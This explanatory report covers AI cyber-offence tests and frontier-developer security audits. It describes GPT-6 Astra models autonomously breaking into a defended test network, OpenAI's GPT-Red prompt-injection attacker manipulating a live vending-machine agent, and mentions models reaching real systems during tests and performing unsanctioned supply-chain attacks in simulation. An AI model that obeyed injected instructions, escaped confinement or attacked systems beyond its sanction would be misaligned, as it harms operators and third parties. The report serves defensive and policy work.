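OpenAI's own experts did much of the work that led it to class GPT-6 Astra as Critical. On 1 December 2026, AISI published evidence from outside the company in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had let three OpenAI models attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for such tests, and two of them broke in every time they finished a run. In AISI's view, the results support the Critical rating. They are also relevant to how developers should test the networks that hold their model weights, since someone trying to steal the weights could use such a model too.

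### The network and the task

AISI built the range, called Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The work took five months. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the network's Windows computers and accounts are divided into three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. The defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity.

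In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find. One of these, The Last Ones, required a 32-step attack on a small, poorly defended network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's caution in May that such results did not show how models would perform against defended company systems. Zero Energy came closer to testing this, as it had stronger defences and AISI neither planted a route nor knew of one.

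Each model started on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no login. It had to gain administrative control of the network's research part and prove this by producing a reusable credential for the administrator's account. AISI told it the goal but gave it no hints.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
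| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need a human team attacking the same range.

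AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI also reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A developer that tests its defences only against known methods would miss attacks of this kind.

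Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence, because 0.05^(1/12) is about 0.78. That rate applies only to Zero Energy. All the runs attacked the same network, so one overlooked weakness could account for every success. A developer would learn more about its own chances from ten runs on ten different hardened networks than from another hundred on this one.

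### How much the test conditions helped the models

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public service, so an ordinary customer could not expect these results. This matters much less for a developer testing its own network, because the developer has to plan for thieves who have found a jailbreak or who run a model that never had effective safeguards.

The lack of human defenders matters more. Zero Energy's automated protection could block some actions, but there was no security team to notice something wrong and disconnect a machine. Breaking in and staying hidden may be quite separate skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on evading detection was 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. An alert security team might therefore have stopped many of AISI's runs.

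Defenders would have had little time to notice the attack. If they have a 20% chance of noticing an intruder each day, as in the earlier example of copying out weights, an attack lasting 42.6 hours goes unnoticed 67% of the time and one lasting 15.4 hours 87% of the time. A fast attacker may set off more alarms per hour, which would offset some of this advantage. Testers can measure how an attack's speed affects detection by having the developer's real security staff defend a copy of the network.

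The network also lacked some protections. AISI turned off Windows features that isolate credentials and other sensitive data from the rest of the machine, because they worked badly on a simulated network. Since the goal was a credential, these features might have made the task harder. Running the range on physical machines would show how much harder. The software updates dated from before September, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A careful developer would have installed newer updates by then.

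A wrongly configured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI says this amounted to assumed breach, where the attacker starts inside the network. The results therefore don't measure how easily a model could get into a company from the internet, but they are still useful to a developer that expects an attacker to get inside by other means, such as bribing an employee. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The mistake went unnoticed through five months of work by specialists and an expert review, so real networks, which change every day, probably contain similar ones.

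The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. This could have helped the models by leaving them less to search, or hindered them by leaving them less to exploit. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the network might be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

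A thief with an administrator's credential would still have to find the model weights and copy them out, and AISI tested neither step.

### Why a security level can lapse

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost is $168 per run, so the $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's weakest attacker, pays for five runs. That covers only the use of the model. The attacker would also need a foothold, a way around the model's safeguards and some luck with the defenders, so Zero Energy is not within every amateur's reach. But the budget limits the technical work less than it did when the work required a skilled team.

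RAND classifies attackers by their resources, and AI now lets attackers do more with the same resources. After a year of progress in AI, a developer that still had every measure in RAND's SL3 benchmark might no longer be able to stop an OC3 attacker, and inspecting the measures would not reveal this.

Suppose an attack costs $1 million today, the most an OC3 group can spend, and the cost halves every six months. It would fall to $10,000, the limit for OC2, in about 3.3 years. If the cost halved once a year, this would take 6.6 years. Nobody knows the real rate. The median cost on Zero Energy fell by 61% between two models released about eleven weeks apart, but two models on one network don't establish a trend. AISI has better data on the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI first measured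 this length doubling every eight months, then in less than five months by February, and that progress has been faster since.

Some safeguards should hold up better than others against AI attackers. A misconfigured server is safe only until somebody finds the mistake, and AI makes the search easier. A hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the network depends less on the attacker's skill. Even if a model broke into the network in 15 hours, copying out the weights could still take days or weeks.

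### Repeating the test with each new model

The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how quickly a reassuring test result can become outdated. OpenAI released Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a developer whose network had withstood Sol in July would have had good reason to repeat the test two months later. Testing once a year would be too infrequent. It would be better to require a new test whenever a model scores clearly higher on a standard set of cyber tasks than the model used in the last test.

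The result also depends on how much computing the attacker gets. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. A test report should therefore state the model, its tools, the token limit, the starting position and the date.

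AI attackers make it affordable to repeat an attack enough times to estimate its success rate. At $168 each, 300 runs cost about $50,000, a tiny fraction of the price of 300 OC3 operations. If one model failed in all 300 runs, its success rate from that starting position would be below about 1% at 95% confidence. This bound would not apply to a different model or a person, whose strengths and weaknesses may differ. Testers could spread the runs over several developers' models, but they would still need human red teams to deceive employees and enter buildings. The specification for a human team should let it use the best models available, because a real attacker would use them.

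Keeping a test difficult is becoming a problem. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI had meant Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, and it now warns that models may overtake new ranges before the ranges are finished. A developer has an easier task than AISI because it has to copy and update its own network rather than design a hard one from scratch.

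### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can run the same attacks on themselves and fix the flaws they find. In July, AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, Chichester, an NCSC official, said the government was using AI to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

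A defender has some advantages in this search, since it can give the model the complete design of the network and doesn't have to hide. A frontier developer can also use its newest model before anyone outside has access to it. Haigh cites an AISI estimate that open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones, and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A developer that starts testing when its model is ready therefore has a few months before attackers can run something similar without safeguards, provided nobody steals or jailbreaks the model first.

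Repairs are the difficult part. A few months are enough to correct software settings but not to rebuild a data centre or replace a generation of chips. The defender has to close every serious route without interrupting its own research, because an attacker needs only one that works. The NCSC advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, so developers should measure the time from each finding to a successful retest. A long list of unrepaired findings may make security worse, because an intruder could steal it.

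Reports of real attacks suggest that attackers are already benefiting from AI. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency said that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. Defenders could have found these weaknesses with the same tools, or in many cases without AI.

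### GPT-Red and its blind spots

AI can also attack the models themselves. A developer's internal AI agents read emails, web pages and code, so an outsider might use prompt injection to gain access to the network through one of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained to make its own models more resistant to attack.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models. In each exercise, GPT-Red controls a specified part of what a defender reads, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and earns a reward if the defender follows the instructions hidden there. The defender earns a reward if it resists and completes its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find better attacks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to help train GPT-5.6.

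In a copy of an earlier experiment, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many attempts each side made, and a difference in attempts could account for part of the gap. GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item and underprice it, and cancel another customer's order.

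Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate is an average over all attempts by the attacker OpenAI had used in training. For a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* gives a success rate of up to 23% against GPT-5.6, down from more than 90% against GPT-5. If each attempt independently succeeded 0.05% of the time, the chance of a success within 15 attempts would be 0.75%, far below the 20% measured for Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark. The 0.05% rate therefore doesn't apply to prompt injection in general, but because the two tests used different kinds of injection, it's unclear how much of the gap comes from training against one attacker.

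The attacker and defenders can share blind spots. If GPT-Red never tries a certain kind of attack, the defenders never learn to resist it, but their scores keep rising. OpenAI's researchers told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red was weak at attacks that need a conversation or use images, and that people still found attacks it missed. OpenAI had already noted in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies. It now gives GPT-Red attacks invented by people and has it search for variations, but this helps only after somebody has found the original attack.

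Independent human testing can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses GPT-Red misses. As an invented example, suppose GPT-Red finds 100 weaknesses and a human team finds 40, including 20 that GPT-Red also found. GPT-Red has then found half of the human team's weaknesses. If it has also found half of all the others, there are about 200 in total, and neither has found 80 of them. If both tend to find the same easy weaknesses, the true total is higher. The human team should therefore work without seeing GPT-Red's results, and a team using another developer's models could provide a further check.

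OpenAI does not plan to release GPT-Red, so its weights also need protection from theft. Others can still discover its methods without the weights, as outside researchers did when they independently devised an attack very similar to one of GPT-Red's at around the same time.

### Verifying isolation before a test

In 2026, AI models in cyber tests reached and attacked real systems, including during an evaluation described in AISI's *Incident Report*. Testers therefore have to verify that a range is isolated before they run a capable model in it.

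A diagram of the network is not sufficient evidence that a model cannot get out. The router fault in Zero Energy opened a route only inside the range, and AISI kept the internet off, but the same kind of mistake at the outer boundary could let a model out. Before the test, a simple program should run on every machine in the range and try to contact a server that the testers control outside it. With 50 machines and six types of connection, all 300 attempts should fail. Somebody other than the network's builders should run this check and repeat it after each change to the network.

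The program will find open connections but not flaws in the software that confines the model. AISI has published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break out of such confinement. Testers also need to rehearse the emergency stop by having a harmless program send data towards the boundary, then timing the alarm and the shutdown of the range. During the Zero Energy runs, AISI separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

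These requirements make a developer's live network a poor place for an autonomous AI attacker. A copy with dummy weights is safer, but it may lack mistakes that exist in the original, so human testers should compare the two. In the test reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI connected the attacker to no real systems, and a language model generated the network's responses. Testers can use such a simulation to learn what a model will attempt, but not whether a developer's defences would have stopped it, because the simulation contains no real defences.

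## Independent audits of developers' security and the laws that require them

A developer that uses an AI to attack a copy of its own network chooses what to copy, when to stop and how much of the result to publish. An outside auditor can make some of these choices instead. The auditor can also check things that an attack rarely tests, such as whether staff followed the rules for access to the model weights throughout the year.

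*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such audits could work and proposes that outsiders verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. Several co-authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, so their employers could benefit if auditing grows.

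### What an audit adds to a developer's own test

A correct audit finding about one system can mislead readers about the security of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer with a well-defended public service and poorly protected training servers. A thief would ignore the service and attack the servers. An auditor hired to examine only the service could not check the servers unless the contract allowed the auditor to widen the scope during the work.

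Auditors also need evidence that the developer did not select for them. Suppose staff open the weights 10,000 times in a year, and the rules require two people to approve each access. The auditor draws 300 accesses at random and finds both approvals for all of them. At 95% confidence, at most about 1% of accesses lacked approval, but that could still be 100 accesses, and one is enough to steal the weights. The auditor should draw the sample from the servers' logs, because an access that nobody approved would not appear in the approval records.

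Customers, insurers and regulators can't each inspect a developer, so they need a conclusion they can share. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, what it left out and why, the reasoning behind each conclusion and the auditor's reservations. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records the developer's objections.

### The proposed assurance levels

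Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusion. They estimate the costs only loosely.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, some internal information, key staff | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
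| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety cases, incident records, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; altered hardware |
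| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks |

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how secure the developer is, so an AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a developer's protection is poor. A developer could make its claim precise by stating both levels, for example that an auditor confirmed its SL3 protection at AAL-2.

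An AAL-1 audit provides little evidence about weight theft, because the auditors mostly query the model and rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they also look at how people make decisions in practice and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they still assume that nobody is deliberately deceiving them. Ruling out deception requires much more work, such as accounting for all of a developer's computing power to check whether it has trained an undisclosed model.

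None of this replaces testing a system by attacking it, so Brundage and colleagues want security audits to centre on adversarial testing. They also want the lead auditor to see the results of any separate penetration tests.

A January 2026 paper recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. It described AAL-3 as at least very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible.

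Even an accurate audit conclusion may soon be out of date, because the developer may change a filter or give a model a new tool a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each conclusion should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. They would examine things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they occur, and leave daily changes to automated monitoring.

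### Security commitments in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's chapter on severe risks. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the Code by January 2026, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

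Each signatory must write a Security Goal that states which attackers its protection should withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory expects given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The signatory then adopts measures to meet the goal. An appendix lists measures for protecting the weights, countering insider threats, and checking these protections through outside reviews and red-teaming. A signatory may substitute its own measures if they achieve the same objectives, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable.

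The Security Goal specifies which attackers to test against, which a promise of "appropriate" security does not. But each developer writes its own goal, and could leave out states by arguing that it doesn't expect them to attack. The requirement to protect against insiders is firmer, and would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's former ASL-3 standard, which excluded insiders with access to systems that process the weights. However, it does not specify how much access the insider has.

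The security commitment lasts until the developer deletes or publishes the weights. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones, as AISI estimates, many closed models could lose this protection within a year. Ending the protection is reasonable if a thief would gain nothing from the older model. But a closed model that is weaker overall may still be better at cyberattacks than the open one, so an auditor should check each dangerous ability separately.

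The developer describes its security in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain the Security Goal, all the protective measures and an explanation of how they meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's study. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. For its most capable models, a developer must usually update the report at least every six months.

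The developer must also attach any available reports from outside security reviews, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A signatory could therefore pay for a red team under a contract that lets it withhold the findings from the AI Office. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking developers, whenever they hire a reviewer, to reserve the right to share the findings.

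The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to evaluate concerns the model, so it is less clear whether it could send a red team into a developer's network or data centre.

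### Illinois, California, New York and the White House accord

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027 and that the audits start in January 2028.

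The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly outside audit of frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. The auditor must determine whether they have substantially complied with the framework, assess their internal controls in detail and explain any material deviations.

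The audit tests compliance and does not require anyone to attack the developer's systems. If a developer's framework promises an annual exercise by an OC3-level red team, the auditor can check that it took place and that the developer acted on the results. A promise of only "reasonable" protection gives the auditor little to check. A developer could therefore make its audits easier by promising less, although it would have to do so publicly and justify any material change.

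| Rule | Developers covered | Start | Security test or document |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Signatories with the most capable models | Duties under the Act from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | A Security Goal and Model Report, with outside review and red-teaming among the listed measures |
| Illinois | Revenue above $500 million and a model above the computing threshold | Disclosure statements in 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | A published framework and an annual outside audit of compliance; no attack required |
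| California | Much the same as Illinois | January 2026 | Published documents; no outside audit required |
| New York | Much the same as Illinois | January 2027 | Published documents; no outside audit required |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | September 2026 | A voluntary promise of an external auditor |

California and New York rely on what developers disclose about their own assessments. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) therefore describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. All three laws can apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An audit done for Illinois could also benefit customers in other states.

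Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty under it. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois law, federal rules can replace the state's requirements only if they demand audits at least as strict. The accord is voluntary, so it would not meet that condition.

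The Illinois text also has a gap in its coverage of theft. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but unauthorised copying of the weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's proposal for federal regulation would count such copying whether or not harm followed.

### Who gets to read the findings

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the complete report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary instead, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker. The auditor would state that the summary is fair.

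The Illinois text requires the developer to publish a redacted report within 30 days and describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. The auditor sees the unredacted material, though the developer may require on-site review and restrict note-taking. State officials are entitled only to a redacted version, so they might not be able to tell if the developer removed too much. They could ask the auditor to certify every redaction, much as METR has publicly assessed the redactions in an Anthropic report after reading the full version.

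An auditor can safely publish some findings, such as which attackers the testers imitated, which systems they left out, how many serious weaknesses they found and how many remained unfixed after the repair deadline. These details would not show an intruder where to look, and customers would learn much more from them than from a statement of substantial compliance.

### Payment and scarce expertise

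Like a red team, an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. Illinois forbids the auditor and developer to have a financial interest in each other and bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but neither rule removes this worry.

Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. If only ten developers needed frontier audits and each paid the same, a firm with no other business would have to audit all ten to keep each one's share at 10%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that audit firms may need clients outside frontier AI.

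Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could also pay for audits. An insurer wants to know the true risk, but it has less reason to care about a catastrophe whose cost far exceeds the policy's limit. A levy would work better if an independent body also assigned the auditors, because developers would then control neither the fee nor the choice of auditor. That body would still need protection from political and industry pressure.

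The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, are a warning against letting a company certify its own products. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

Independent experts are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Ordinary security auditors are much easier to find, but few know how to protect model weights or detect tampering with training data. A lead auditor can bring together specialists from several firms, provided one of them takes responsibility for the overall conclusion.

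The field also lacks agreed methods. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among their priorities for AI security. If a government made AAL-2 audits compulsory before enough people could do them, auditors would have a strong incentive to produce quick, shallow reports.

### Rotation, cleared assessors and resident inspectors

Changing auditors every few years brings in people who have no earlier conclusion to defend. But a new team needs months to understand a developer's systems, and AAL-3 depends on a lead auditor who stays for several years. With so few qualified firms, compulsory rotation might also only move the same clients among the same firms. It would be better to keep the firm for longer and regularly replace the people who choose the samples and lead the test attacks.

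Assessors with security clearances could learn from intelligence agencies how states currently attack, and Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits may require them. Clearances take a long time to get and would exclude many foreign specialists, and cleared assessors could publish less of their reasoning. A small cleared group could choose the attack scenarios and review the results, and other auditors could do the work that doesn't require secret information.

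Resident inspectors would work at the developer's site all year, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Suppose a faulty rule leaves a weight server open for 30 days. An auditor who visits on one random day of the year has an 8% chance of being there during the fault, and one who makes 12 unannounced visits has a 64% chance. A resident inspector would be there throughout and could notice it at once. A later visitor may also find the fault in the logs, but only if the logs are complete.

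Resident inspectors who work with the same engineers every day may become reluctant to criticise them. Fixed terms and a salary paid by someone other than the developer would help. Resident inspectors would also have wide access, which the developer would need to control as strictly as an outside evaluator's.

### Do better audits mean fewer incidents?

Auditors tend to check what is easy to document, and companies then improve their documents. This has gone badly in financial auditing, where Enron and Wirecard both committed fraud while being audited. The public still tends to think that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. Brundage and colleagues want a body that inspects the auditors, for example by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. If the two reached different conclusions, users would know that the first result depended heavily on who did the audit.

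Frontier AI audits are too new to show whether developers with higher audit scores suffer fewer security incidents, but evidence from other fields could guide how the audits are designed. Brundage and colleagues cite research in financial auditing suggesting that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings. They also note that few studies have tested alternatives to letting companies pay their auditors.

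Counting incidents at AI developers won't soon show whether those with good audit scores have fewer of them. If a good score halved the annual chance of a serious incident from 20% to 10%, a study would need about 200 company-years of data in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. With five high-scoring developers and five low-scoring ones, that would take 40 years. The results might also make the more secure developers look worse, because a developer with good monitoring discovers incidents that a careless one misses.

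A controlled comparison would be quicker than waiting for a real theft to become public, which might take years. Several auditors could score the same developers, and a red team that had not seen the scores would then try to steal dummy weights from each. If the team got no further against the high-scoring developers than against the others, the audits would not be measuring resistance to theft. A study of ten developers would be small, but every exercise would provide a result.
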